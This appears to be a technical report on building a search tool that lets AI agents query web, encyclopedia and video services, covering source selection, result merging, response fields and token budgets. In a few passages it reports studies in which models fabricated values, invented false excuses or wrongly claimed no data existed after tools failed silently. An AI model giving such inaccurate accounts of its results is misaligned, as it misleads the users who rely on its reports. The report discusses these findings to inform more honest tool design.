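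Models that can choose their own tools do not always use them well. *InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 621 tasks with 77 tools, after removing tasks that an agent could solve by web search alone. Adding specialised tools to web search improved results for maps and video but worsened them for medicine, finance and tasks that spanned several fields. Choosing the wrong tool or using a tool incorrectly caused 22.4% of failures. The finance tasks alone came with 29 tools, so choosing among three search services should be much easier. Newer models may also be more careful.

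An agent with only a few tools can still confuse them if they look alike. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites studies in which models called tools less accurately as the list grew or as similar tools were added. The three search tools all accept a query, so their descriptions have to make the differences clear. The video tool's description, for example, should state that its results contain no transcripts.

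Tan and colleagues tested whether one agent should hold all the search tools. In the flat version, a single 7-billion-parameter model could search local text, a local knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) and the web, and could open web pages. In the hierarchical version, one agent specialised in the local sources and another in the web, and a planner decided whether to call either or both. The hierarchical version gave more answers that were exactly correct on all six benchmarks, by 3 to 11 percentage points. On HotpotQA, it scored 53.25% and the flat version 42.00%.

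The flat agent learned to avoid the web, which was the harder source. Late in training, web tools made up only 18.5% of its search calls. On Natural Questions, its web searches returned the correct answer for 23.5% of questions, compared with 81.25% for the hierarchical system. Training rewarded correct answers, which were easier to find in the local collection. An agent using a hybrid tool could similarly learn to favor the encyclopedia if that source is usually enough.

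The comparison is not entirely even, because the planner's two helpers had their own training first and a filter removed irrelevant evidence before the planner read it. Without the filter, the planner's score on HotpotQA dropped to 48.50%, so the filter accounts for part of the lead. The hierarchical system was also slower on multi-step questions, at an estimated 14.79 seconds against 10.04. Two extra agents seem excessive for three services that each take a short query. They make more sense when using a source takes several steps, such as finding a video, fetching its transcript and locating the right passage.

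Another option is to let a router advise the agent. *Wayfinder* (Romero and Karypis, 2026) tested this with five distinct sources (email, chat, an issue tracker, a wiki and code) and GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, as the agent. Each setup was scored from 0 to 100 on how well the documents the agent cited matched the relevant ones. No router beat letting the agent search all five sources, which scored 87.44. But a router that compared the query with a description of each source scored 85.31 and cut searches by 70.4%. Another router, a language model prompted with summaries of the sources, scored only 24.18.

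These savings depend on confining the agent to the recommended sources, which is how Romero and Karypis measured them. When their own router, Wayfinder, only recommended sources, the agent searched more than it did without a router.

Wayfinder learns from the agent's citations. When the agent cites a document that a search returned, the router stores the document with the query and uses these records to guide later choices. This helped most when the sources were about fifty slices of a single collection with similar descriptions. In that setting, it raised the citation score on one benchmark from 33.02 to 50.88 and cut searches by 73.7%. A web engine, an encyclopedia and a video index are easy to tell apart, so good descriptions should be enough to choose between them.

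*OmniRetrieval* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes its final choice after seeing the search results. The system covers 309 text collections, databases and knowledge graphs. A language model shortlists about three, writes a suitable query for each, and selects the relevant evidence from the results. Retrieval accuracy averaged 44.34% across five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 39.98% when the model had to commit to one source at the start. Perfect selection would have given 61.85%. With only three services, a shortlist of three means querying all of them, so the study supports searching widely and filtering afterwards.

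None of these experiments compares a "services" field with separate tools, but together they support a simple design for a three-service tool. It would search the web and the encyclopedia by default, let the agent name other services or narrow the search, and limit how much text it returns. It would search the video index only on request, because the index has a daily allowance and its results need a further step before the agent can use their content. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends two practices that fit this design, which are trying the next-best source when the first returns weak results and logging every routing decision. The log would show how often agents request a video and then cite it, and whether the default should change.

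## How are results from different services merged?

The tool gets a ranked list from each service and has to merge them into a single output. The best-known merging formulas rank documents higher when they appear in several lists, but the web, an encyclopedia and a video index seldom return the same document. Without shared results, most of these formulas do little more than alternate between the lists.

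### Why raw scores cannot be compared

A search engine usually gives each result a score and sorts by it, but different engines use different scales, so scores from the three services can't be compared directly. Shokouhi and Si mention one ranking method that produces negative scores and another that produces scores between zero and one. Sorting their results together by score would put everything from the second method ahead of everything from the first.

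Scores from different engines would not be comparable even if every engine used the same formula, because the extra weight given to rare words depends on the collection. "Bowline" is rare on the web but common on a site about knots, so the same page could score higher in a web index than in the site's own index.

Vector search has a similar problem. *Federated Vector Retrieval across Heterogeneous VectorDBs* (Lim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) studies indexes that rely on different neural networks. Each network turns the same text into a different list of numbers (a vector), sometimes of a different length, so a similarity of 0.8 in one index may indicate a weaker match than 0.7 in another. The paper's system learns to translate vectors between indexes and scores each result twice, once in its own index and once after translation. It reached up to 3.59 times higher NDCG@10 than the alternatives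 tested. But it needs the results' vectors, and public search services normally return only text and details such as dates.

Some services return no scores, so their results are usually scored by rank instead. With 1,000 results, for example, the first gets 1, the second 0.999, and so on. Ranks are not fully comparable either, since a video index has a top result even when none of its videos are relevant.

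### Round-robin, CombSUM and CombMNZ

The simplest merging rule, round-robin, ignores scores. It takes the first result from each service, then the second from each, and so on:

w₁, e₁, v₁, w₂, e₂, v₂, …

Here *w*, *e* and *v* stand for web, encyclopedia and video results. The rule makes sense if the services are about equally good and hold similar numbers of relevant documents. But if someone asks only about the history of the bowline, a third of the results will still be videos.

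CombSUM and CombMNZ add up scores, so they first need a common scale. A common choice is min–max normalisation, which gives the best result in each list a 1 and the worst a 0:

ŝ = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

The two rules then score each document *d* as follows, where *n(d)* is the number of lists that contain it:

CombSUM(d) = Σ ŝᵢ(d)

CombMNZ(d) = n(d) · Σ ŝᵢ(d)

A document with normalised scores of 0.6 and 0.5 in two lists gets 1.1 from CombSUM and 2.2 from CombMNZ. A document with a perfect score in only one list gets 1 from both. Both rules rank the first document higher, on the reasoning that a document found by several search engines is more likely to be relevant. Two related rules, CombMax and CombMin, keep only a document's highest or lowest score.

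Normalisation can give useless results from one service the same scores as good results from another. Suppose a web engine scores three pages 14.2, 11.0 and 6.2, and a video index scores three equally useless videos 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29. After min–max normalisation, the pages score 1, 0.6 and 0, and the videos score 1, 0.5 and 0. The first video ties with the best page, and the second scores nearly as high as a good one. Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) also caution in *The Fusion Tax* that min–max normalisation is sensitive to outliers and to the length of the list.

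### CORI, SSL and SAFE: estimating comparable scores

Researchers on federated search developed methods that estimate the score each document would have got from a single engine covering every collection. Shokouhi and Si describe three of these methods.

CORI adjusts a document's score according to how well its collection matches the query. If *D* is the document's normalised score and *C* is the collection's, the merged score is

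(D + 0.4 · D · C) / 1.4

A document's score of 0.8 stays the same if the collection is a perfect match (*C* = 1), but falls to 0.57 if the collection is the worst possible match (*C* = 0). A hybrid tool with a router could use the router's probability for each service as *C*. The 0.4 is a fixed rule of thumb that may not suit every kind of query or collection.

SSL, short for semi-supervised learning, requires some preparation. The broker downloads a sample of documents from every collection and puts them in one central index. When a query comes in, it searches both the collections and the central index. Some of the results will be in the sample, so they have two scores, one from their own collection and one from the central index. The broker uses these pairs to fit a straight line for each collection,

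central score = a · collection score + b

and then uses the line to convert the scores of all the other results. It needs at least three such pairs. If it has fewer, it can ask for longer lists or download some of the results and score them itself.

SAFE (sample-agglomerate fitting estimate) also uses a central sample, but the results do not have to be in it. If a collection has a million documents and the sample has 1,000 of them, each sampled document represents about 1,000 documents in the collection. The broker ranks the sampled documents for the query, fits a curve of how scores fall with rank, and uses it to estimate the scores of the collection's top results.

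These methods suit a company that searches a few dozen text databases, but they are much harder to apply to the open web. A sample of a million pages from an index of billions would seldom include any of the top ten results for a query, so SSL would usually have no pairs. Each page in the sample would also stand for thousands of others, so SAFE would have to estimate the scores of the top ten from pages much further down. Videos add another difficulty because their scores have to be comparable with those of pages. Researchers have tried using the share of people who click on each result, but people click more on prominently displayed results, and agents don't click.

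### Reciprocal rank fusion

Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) uses only ranks. Its inventors, Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, give the formula as

RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (k + rᵢ(d))

where *rᵢ(d)* is the document's rank in list *i*, and *k* is a constant, usually 60. The constant limits how much any one engine's favourite can dominate. With *k* = 0, a first place is worth twice as much as a second place. With *k* = 60, the two are worth 1/61 and 1/62, a difference of less than 2%.

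The choice of *k* = 60 for reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) came from a pilot study that combined 30 configurations of one search engine. The study measured mean average precision (MAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top. MAP was 0.2072 with *k* = 0, 0.2145 with *k* = 60 and 0.2098 with *k* = 500, so the exact value matters little. RRF was then tested on rankings that research teams had submitted to TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, and on LETOR 3, a dataset for training ranking models. One of the rival methods, Condorcet Fuse, places one document above another if most of the lists rank it higher.

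| Test (MAP) | RRF | Best single ranking | Condorcet Fuse | CombMNZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, first collection | 0.2145 | 0.2016 | 0.2074 | 0.2039 |
| TREC 3 | 0.4350 | 0.4226 | 0.4256 | 0.4381 |
| TREC 5 | 0.3394 | 0.3165 | 0.3213 | 0.3237 |
| TREC 9 | 0.2830 | 0.3519 | 0.2750 | 0.2671 |
| TREC 2004 Robust | 0.3686 | 0.3586 | 0.3652 | 0.3575 |
| LETOR 3 | 0.6051 | 0.5846 | 0.5917 | 0.6107 |

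RRF beat Condorcet Fuse in every test, and beat the best single ranking in all but TREC 9, where a person had helped produce the winning ranking. In the pilot and TREC tests, it was on average 4 to 5% better than the alternatives. The evidence that RRF beats CombMNZ is weaker. RRF won six of the seven comparisons that Cormack and colleagues counted. They report a p-value of about 0.04, but the sign test they used gives 0.06 for that result. On LETOR 3, CombMNZ was slightly ahead.

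In all these tests, the lists ranked the same documents. The original formula defines each list as an ordering of one shared set, so every document has a rank in every list. If one engine ranked a good document too low, higher ranks from the other engines could make up for it. A web engine can't correct a video index this way, because most of the videos are not in its list.

Even with a shared collection, RRF can make results worse. Chauhan and Agarwal combined one keyword search and one vector search on seven datasets. RRF did worse than vector search alone on five of them, and it lowered the score of 15 to 33% of queries. It did best when the two searches were about equally good. On a set of questions about COVID-19 research, keyword search scored 0.656, vector search 0.666 and RRF 0.801. When vector search was clearly better, a weighted sum of normalised scores, with 70% of the weight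 on vector search, usually beat RRF. RRF uses only ranks, so it treats a near-perfect match and a weak one alike if both come first.

Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) is the recommended or only method in several search products, including Elasticsearch and Azure AI Search. Weaviate made it the default but later switched to normalised scores after running its own benchmarks. A hybrid tool that receives no scores cannot normalise them, so its realistic alternatives to RRF are round-robin, a model that reads the results, or no merging.

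### RRF with a web, encyclopedia and video list

Each service returns only its top results, so most documents have no rank in most lists. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), which describes a memory system for agents, follows the usual practice of adding nothing to an item's score for a list that does not contain it.

Suppose each of the three services returns ten results and no document appears twice. With *k* = 60, all three first results score 1/61, all three second results score 1/62, and so on down to 1/70. The merged list is the same as round-robin would produce. Shokouhi and Si make the same point about CombSUM and CombMNZ, which also produce a round-robin order when no results overlap, if the scores come from ranks. If the services supply their own relevance scores, the order depends on how the tool normalises them.

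Three results tie for every place in this list, so the order within each round depends on how the program breaks ties. Chauhan and Agarwal broke ties by document identifier. If a tool used web addresses as identifiers and sorted them alphabetically, en.wikipedia.org would come first in every round, followed by www.thebmc.co.uk and then www.youtube.com. If the tool returned only ten results, the tie-break would also determine which service got the tenth place. A developer should therefore choose the order deliberately, for instance by putting the service that best fits the query first.

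A document that appears in two lists has a large advantage. Even at rank 61 in both, it scores 2/121 (0.01653), slightly more than the 1/61 (0.01639) of a document that ranks first in only one. With ten results per service, every document in two lists therefore outscores every document in only one. A developer would have to set *k* below 8 for one first place to outscore two tenth places.

Developers can also give each service a weight. *Do Static Embeddings Add Value to Hybrid Dutch Retrieval?* (2026) uses weights that add up to 1, and each weight replaces the 1 at the top of the fraction for its list. With *k* = 60, small changes in weight have large effects. If web results have a weight of 1 and videos a weight of *w*, the first video falls below the tenth web result when

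w / 61 < 1 / 70

that is, when *w* is below about 0.87. A split of 0.35 for the web, 0.35 for the encyclopedia and 0.30 for video looks fairly even, but it puts the best video after all twenty of the other results. With *k* = 0, the video weight would have to fall below a tenth of the web weight for the same thing to happen. A developer who wants one video near the top would do better to reserve a place for it than to adjust its weight.

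### What interleaving costs

Round-robin merging gives a service with no useful results as many places as one with ten good ones. In *FeB4RAG*, Wang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2024) tested how much this affects a model's answers. They built 16 simulated search engines, each with its own collection, such as biomedical papers, news or tweets, and wrote or selected 790 requests like those people might send to a chatbot. Two language models judged about 60% of the search results irrelevant.

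The simple system sent each request to all 16 engines and gave GPT-4 the first result from each. The ideal system used the relevance labels to skip engines with nothing relevant, drop irrelevant results and put the most relevant first. It also gave GPT-4 at most 16 results. The researchers compared the two systems' answers to 80 requests and preferred the ideal system's more often, mainly because its answers covered the request better and, to a lesser extent, because its answers were more accurate. The two systems' answers hardly differed in clarity or in consistency with the cited sources.

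The experiment changed both the choice of engines and the merging, so it can't show how much of the difference came from merging. The gain is also an upper limit, because in real use the relevant results aren't known in advance. The loss would probably be smaller with a current model and only three services. A specialised engine had only one of the 16 places in this test, whereas each service in a three-service tool gets at least three of the first ten.

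### One article, two votes

The lists from a hybrid tool do overlap in one predictable way: web engines also index Wikipedia and YouTube. For the bowline question, the lists might produce these RRF scores:

| Result | Web rank | Encyclopedia rank | Video rank | RRF score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia article on the bowline | 3 | 1 | – | 1/63 + 1/61 = 0.0323 |
| BMC page on the coroner's case | 1 | – | – | 1/61 = 0.0164 |
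| Video tutorial | – | – | 1 | 1/61 = 0.0164 |
| Article in Climbing | 2 | – | – | 1/62 = 0.0161 |

The Wikipedia article scores almost twice as much as the BMC page, although the web engine ranked it lower. Two engines ranked the article highly, which is some evidence that it fits the query. But the encyclopedia search could not have returned the BMC page, because the page isn't in the encyclopedia. Since both engines found the same Wikipedia text, their agreement is no evidence that the text is correct.

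The tool can avoid this by grouping copies of the same page before it merges the lists, and counting only each page's best rank. The Wikipedia article then scores 1/61 and ties with the BMC page and the tutorial. The tool should keep whichever copy has more text, which is usually the web result if the web service extracts passages.

Early metasearch engines such as MetaCrawler compared web addresses to find exact duplicates. The addresses need to be standardized first, because one page can have a desktop address, a mobile address and versions with tracking codes at the end. The encyclopedia's search may return only a title, which the tool has to convert into an address. A tool that skips these steps will list the same article twice instead of giving it credit for appearing in both sets of results.

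Near duplicates, such as a news agency story on several sites, have different addresses and slightly different text. Shokouhi and Si describe one method for finding them, the grainy hash vector, which splits each document into short runs of text and stores a compact fingerprint of them. Two documents that share many identical runs are probably copies. In tests on three sets of overlapping collections, the method found and removed duplicates effectively. But it needs the text of the page, because two engines may show different snippets of the same page.

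Results can also repeat the same information in different words. Medrano, Verma and Chhabra (2026) studied this at Dell in *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion*. They had a model reword each of 115 support questions, then searched with both versions. With two of their three rewording prompts, the two top-ten lists shared only about one result on average. But many of the new passages repeated what others already covered, and some pushed useful passages out of the final results.

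Removing near-duplicate results is risky. Two pages about tying in with a bowline may be nearly identical, except that one warns climbers to add a stopper knot. A program that removes one of them as a duplicate could remove the page with the warning.

### Reranking with a model

A reranker avoids the problem of incomparable scores by scoring every result again. The usual kind, a cross-encoder, is a model that reads the query and one result together and estimates how relevant the result is. Because the same model scores everything, the tool can sort results from all the services into one list.

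The reranker needs text from each result. Shokouhi and Si cite one experiment that reranked results using their titles and snippets, and another that downloaded only the first part of each page, such as the first four kilobytes, and did about as well as with complete pages. Videos are at a disadvantage because the reranker may have only their titles and descriptions. If the tool gives video frames to a multimodal model, the modality gap described earlier may favour written results.

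A reranker can make the earlier merging step almost irrelevant. Chauhan and Agarwal reranked the top 30 results from vector search alone and from a weighted merge of vector and keyword search. The final NDCG@10 scores differed by at most 0.011, except where vector and keyword search were about equally good. But the reranker improved the results of every search method on only three of the seven datasets.

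The benefit of extra searches can also disappear when the output has a fixed length. Medrano and colleagues reranked the results for the original and reworded questions separately, merged the two lists with RRF and kept ten passages. The correct help article was among the ten for 44 to 48% of questions, compared with 50 to 51% when they searched only for the original question, a difference of only four to seven questions. The share of questions with the correct article in the top three rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. The study also covers only one company's help articles and uses made-up questions.

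The choice of query for the reranker had a much larger effect. When Medrano and colleagues reranked the merged list against the reworded question instead of the original, the share of questions with the correct article in first place fell from about 30% to between 8 and 16%. A tool that accepts a different query for each service should therefore also let the agent provide the full question for reranking. If the reranker uses only the encyclopedia query "bowline", it can't identify which results are about climbing safety.

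Most rerankers learn from people's judgements of relevance, but the results people judge relevant may not be the ones that help a model answer. In *Towards a Search Engine for Machines*, Salemi and Zamani (2024) trained one reranker on feedback from 18 RAG systems, which measured how well each system did its task with each document. For 61% of the systems, this reranker worked significantly better than one trained for that system alone, and it was not significantly worse for any. But on new kinds of task, it gave no significant improvement over ordinary keyword ranking. A developer would therefore need feedback from tasks like those the agent does.

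### Separate lists, or merging by the agent

The tool can also leave the lists separate and return, for example, five web results, three encyclopedia articles and two videos, each group under its own heading. This avoids comparing pages with videos. When the lists have no results in common, keeping them separate loses very little, because RRF would only have interleaved them. Separate lists also let the agent ignore a whole group if it needs only a demonstration or only the history. The developer must still decide how many results each service gets and which group comes first.

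When the services return separate lists, the agent merges them. Agents do this to some extent whenever they read search results, but a developer can make it an explicit step. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* tests this with a system called MultiSearch. At each step, the agent writes three queries, which can reword the question, add related terms or split the question into parts. Each query returns three documents, and the program removes repeats before the agent writes a merged passage.

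The researchers trained small models to do this with reinforcement learning. Most of the reward came from the final answer. If the answer was at least partly correct, the model got a bonus of 0.1 for writing more than two queries per step on average, and another 0.1 if the correct answer appeared in one of its merged passages. They then removed parts of the system one by one and measured the average share of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering benchmarks, using a model with 3 billion parameters:

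| Version | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full system | 41.6% |
| Without the bonus for merging | 40.4% |
| Without either bonus | 39.7% |
| Without either bonus or the merging step | 38.6% |
| One query at a time, rewarded only for the answer | 37.4% |

The merging step by itself added about one percentage point, and so did searching with several queries. The two bonuses together added almost two more. Results were best with three queries and three documents per query, and more of either made them worse.

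Changing which component merged the results had a larger effect. When a program selected passages by how many important words they shared with the question, the score fell to 30.8%. Passages that resemble the question often don't contain the answer. When a second model of the same size wrote the merged passage, the score was 35.5%. This comparison favours the agent, because the researchers had trained the agent, but not the second model, to merge results.

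MultiSearch sends several queries to one collection, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so it shows that a model can learn to combine overlapping text from one source. That is easier than combining a safety notice, an encyclopedia article and a video description. The researchers did not test it on live web search. A current frontier model could probably write a useful merged passage without special training, but the gain might be smaller, since such a model may already do much of the merging in its reasoning.

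In MultiSearch, the original documents stay in the context and the agent's summary comes after them, so merging doesn't save space by itself. A scaffold could delete the documents after the merge, but the agent couldn't then check a quotation or notice a warning it had left out. For the bowline, a safer compromise is to keep the few results the agent used and delete the rest.

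## What should the tool tell the agent?

A hybrid search tool merges its results and returns them as text. Everything the agent knows about the search comes from that text, the tool's description and the list of request fields. The agent can't tell that the video service timed out, or that a page continues past the last line it received, unless the response includes this information. Most of the fields below each prevent a specific mistake.

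### The request

| Field | Rule | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Query | One text for all services, or a separate text for each | An encyclopedia search fails on a query written for the web |
| Services | Any of "web", "encyclopedia" and "video" | The agent makes up a name, such as "wiki", and the tool ignores it |
| Date range | Earliest and latest publication date, each as year-month-day | A service ignores a date it can't read, and old pages pass for recent ones |
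| Language | A standard code, such as "en" | The tool searches the wrong language edition of the encyclopedia |
| Number of results | A number per service, up to a stated maximum | The agent takes a short list for a complete one |

The tool should reject a request that breaks these rules, because many services don't. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial data services from 27 vendors with faulty requests. One people-search service expected company sizes in the form "51,200". A request with "51-200" instead returned 160,884 people, exactly as many as with no size limit, and no error. All 111 faulty requests produced an error when the interface's specification let a program check the values, but 44 of 61 failed silently when only a sentence described the allowed values.

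Listing a field's allowed values also changes what models write. Li and colleagues tested models on a field for a person's department, which accepted at least 18 names but had only one example in its description. The models chose an unaccepted name in all 88 attempts. After the researchers added the accepted names to the specification, the models chose an unaccepted name in none of 89 attempts. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, the company that relayed the requests, but listing the accepted names doesn't depend on its product.

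Limits on the number of results can fail silently too. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked public research databases for more records per page than they allow. Six of the 14 databases the researchers could test returned fewer records without an error. A hybrid tool should therefore report how many results it asked for, how many it got, and any setting it couldn't apply. For example, Wikipedia's search results give the time of an article's last edit, so a limit on publication dates has no clear meaning there.

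Extra fields can lead models to make up values. When Li and colleagues showed models all twenty fields of one interface, every call from two of the models included a value the model couldn't know, such as a marker for the next page of results. Five other models never did this. It is better to leave out fields that agents seldom need.

### The response

Each result needs a label for nearly everything that a person would see from the layout of a page:

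| Field | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Service | The agent counts one Wikipedia article, found by two services, as two sources |
| Rank within the service | The agent takes a place in the merged list for a measure of relevance |
| Address | The agent can't open the page, or guesses the address when it cites it |
| Title | The agent cites the wrong page or video |
| Publisher | The agent credits YouTube with a claim made by an unknown uploader |
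| Publication date | The agent presents old advice as current |
| Retrieval date | The agent takes a stored copy for the live page |
| Kind of text (snippet, extract or transcript) | The agent describes a video after reading only its description |
| Whether the tool cut the text | The agent concludes that a page contains no warning |

The publisher and dates also help an agent judge a source's reliability. If a service doesn't supply one of these details, the tool should write "unknown" instead of a guess, such as the date of the search.

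The response also needs a status for each service. Suppose an agent sends "bowline climbing harness safety" to all three services and asks for one result from each. This made-up response shows a web result, an encyclopedia search that found nothing and a video search that timed out:

```
{
  "services": {
    "web": {"status": "ok", "requested": 1, "returned": 1},
    "encyclopedia": {"status": "no_results",
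      "note": "No article has all four words. Try a name."},
    "video": {"status": "timed_out", "waited_seconds": 3,
      "note": "Suitable videos may exist. Try once more."}
  },
  "results": [{
    "service": "web",
    "rank_in_service": 1,
    "address": "example.org/bowline-harness",
    "title": "Tying in with a bowline",
    "publisher": "Example Climbing Club",
    "published": "2019-05-14",
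    "retrieved": "2026-12-01",
    "kind_of_text": "extract",
    "cut": true,
    "text": "A bowline is easy to untie after a fall, but"
  }]
}
```

The agent now has a reason to search the encyclopedia for "bowline" alone, repeat the video search, and open the web page to read what follows "but".

The notes follow advice from Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (2025). It recommends that an error message explain what to change, and that a shortened response suggest a next step, such as several narrow searches instead of a broad one. It also recommends replacing long strings of letters and digits with readable names, a change that reduced Claude's errors in retrieval tasks. Performance can also depend on whether the response is in JSON, as above, or another format such as XML or Markdown, but no format is best for every model and task.

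Agents need the "cut" field because they often don't mention missing results on their own. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) reports 91 confirmed silent failures in an agent's use of 15 scientific databases, most often missing data or fields. The agent generally reported obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that a limit might have shortened a list. The researchers looked for likely failures before testing, so the 91 cases don't show how common the problem is.

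### No results, failed searches and irrelevant results

The tool should tell the agent whether each service found no match, timed out, ran out of quota or was deliberately skipped. An agent that gets only an empty list after a timeout may wrongly report that no suitable video exists, or give up on a search that would have worked a second later. If it mistakes a completed search with no match for a timeout, it wastes calls repeating the same query. When the quota is used up, the agent should neither repeat the query nor report that no video exists.

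In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested how the status a tool returns affects the honesty of a model's answers. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash request company data, such as account balances, from tools that never returned a usable value. When the response had the status "error", the model gave no dishonest answers. When the status was "ok", 8.1% of its answers were dishonest if the result was empty, and 45.3% if the value was blacked out. The dishonest answers contained made-up or meaningless values, or false excuses such as a policy that didn't exist.

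When the model had to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before it answered, the overall fabrication rate fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. A hybrid tool's developer could add this requirement to the agent's instructions. The main test used one fairly old model, though three others also fabricated less when told to verify the tool's output.

Li and colleagues tested models in 94 runs where a service misinterpreted a query and returned nothing. The models wrongly told the user that no data existed in 41% of these runs (28% without any hedge) and invented a figure in 12%. They tried another value in only 11 runs, and never found the data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) likewise traces made-up answers to the moment an agent first accepts faulty data, before it retries anything.

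A search can also succeed technically and return only irrelevant pages. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, took 557 questions and removed the passages that could answer them from a Wikipedia index. They then varied what the search tool returned. The table shows how often three models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5) admitted that they didn't know:

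| What the tool returned | Admitted not knowing |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages | 24.4% |
| The same passages, with a low-confidence warning | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| A bare code for "no result" | 79.5% |
| The code and a sentence explaining that the index may lack the answer | 83.7% |
| The explanation, plus advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

An explanation is therefore worth the few tokens it uses, but a warning next to irrelevant text has little effect. The stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, behaved differently. With the explanation, they admitted not knowing only 3.2% of the time, up from 1.4% without it. They mostly answered from memory, and were right on 39% of the questions. An instruction in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, worked better and raised the rate of admitting not knowing to 17.3%.

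The experiment assumes that the tool can detect when an answer is missing, which is hard. Chandradevan and colleagues also tried a reranker, configured to wrongly refuse at most about 5% of answerable questions. It caught only 26% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 39% in the other. A hybrid tool can reliably report that a service returned no results, but not that all the results a service returned are useless.

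The tool should remove any result it can prove is wrong. Dip and colleagues had seven models count the records in a catalogue that silently ignored part of each request. With no safeguard, 74.0% of the answers were wrong. A warning that the count had failed a consistency check reduced this only to 70.1%. Also allowing the models to answer that the count couldn't be determined reduced it to 18.2%, and withholding the count reduced it to 1.7%, mostly because the models then gave no number at all. A search tool can similarly leave out any result dated outside the requested range.

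### What belongs in the description

The description has to cover what the fields can't, including what each service misses and what the order of the results means. For the three-service tool, it might read:

> This tool searches the web, an English encyclopedia and a video index. For the encyclopedia, use a name or one to three words. Video results contain titles and descriptions, but no speech or pictures. Web search misses pages that require a login, and very new pages and videos may be missing from all three services. Results alternate between services, so a higher place does not mean a result is more relevant, accurate or recent. Check each service's status. "No results" means that nothing matched this query, but relevant material may still exist.

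The sentence about order is needed because a model has probably seen many ranked lists with the best result first, but here a tie-break alone may decide which result comes first.

Agents sometimes misunderstand search tools. *Needle in the Web* (2025) found that open-source agents often confused searching the whole web with searching a single site. When Anthropic launched its web search tool, Claude kept needlessly adding "2025" to queries, which made the results worse. Anthropic fixed this by improving the tool's description. It also credits small changes to tool descriptions with helping an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, achieve a record score on a software-repair benchmark, but gives no before-and-after figures. The evidence for careful descriptions is weaker than the evidence for clear statuses, and developers would benefit from testing any wording on real tasks.

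### What fifteen results cost

Suppose each of the three services returns five results. Returning all 15 pages in full, at 2,000 tokens each, would use 30,000 tokens. Returning 100-token snippets would use 1,500, and opening two full pages would add 4,000, for a total of 5,500, or 82% less. If the title, address, dates and labels take up 80 tokens per result, the total rises to 6,700.

Five searches at 30,000 tokens each come to 150,000 tokens, more than the 128,000-token context limit of OpenAI's web search tool. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, limits each tool response to 25,000 tokens by default, so even one such search would be too long. A research agent in *Dr.Credit* (2026) has a context of only 32,768 tokens. Its tools return at most 4,096 tokens per search and 2,048 per opened page, so a search followed by two pages uses at most a quarter of the context.

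The saving depends on the agent choosing the right two pages after seeing only 100 tokens of each. An agent that reads only snippets can miss conditions and exceptions, such as the need for a stopper knot, or fail to notice that two sources disagree. In *Needle in the Web*, an agent that received only matching pieces of pages sometimes had the correct page in its results but left it out of its answer. Cutting every page at the same length also loses information. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark of 830 difficult research questions, normally gives agents the first 512 tokens of each document. For 13.5% of the questions, no document known to hold the answer has it in those tokens.

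Even so, short responses work well if the agent can go back for more. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, ran GPT-5.4 on the BrowseComp-Plus questions with three sets of search tools:

| Tools | Tokens per search | Searches per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 26,316 | 4.5 | 84.70% |
| OpenResearcher | 3,690 | 12.1 | 91.45% |
| CORE | 3,365 | 16.8 | 94.94% |

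With CORE, the model searched nearly four times as often as with Tongyi DeepResearch, but its searches returned about half as many tokens in total. CORE also reranks its results, so the shorter output doesn't explain the whole difference.

CORE finds passages of up to 1,024 tokens and returns the most relevant part of each, roughly 100 tokens. In a separate test, a smaller model answered 62.61% of questions correctly with plain passage search. Reranking and snippets raised this to 70.84%. Letting the agent read the text around a snippet, and replacing repeated snippets with a short reference, raised it to 80.12%. Vuong and colleagues tested fixed collections of text, not the live web or video.

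A tool can also help the agent choose which part of a page to read. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Sieve, a system whose results show a page's title, its section headings and a 25-token snippet. The agent then fetches one section. Compared with the most accurate setups that opened whole pages, Sieve used 20.7 to 50.6% fewer tokens and scored 0.7 to 3.1 points higher on three benchmarks. Part of the gain came from its more precise queries, which can, for example, require a word in the title. Section headings would be especially useful in encyclopedia results, since someone asking about the bowline's origin needs only the history section.

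Anthropic suggests letting the agent choose between concise and detailed responses. In its example from the messaging service Slack, the concise response takes 72 tokens and the detailed one takes 206, because only the detailed one includes the identifiers needed for further calls. A search tool shouldn't save tokens by dropping URLs, since the agent needs them to open and cite pages.

### The search tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

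In late 2026, the three companies' own web search tools supply only some of these fields:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Search, open a page, find text within it | Search, and filter results with code in newer versions | Run one or more searches |
| Main settings for developers | Allowed or blocked sites, amount of text, live or stored pages | Allowed or blocked sites, maximum searches, user's rough location | None in the basic guide |
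| Source details for developers | Address and title of each citation, and a list of all addresses consulted | Address, title, date of last update, encrypted text | Address and title of each citation |
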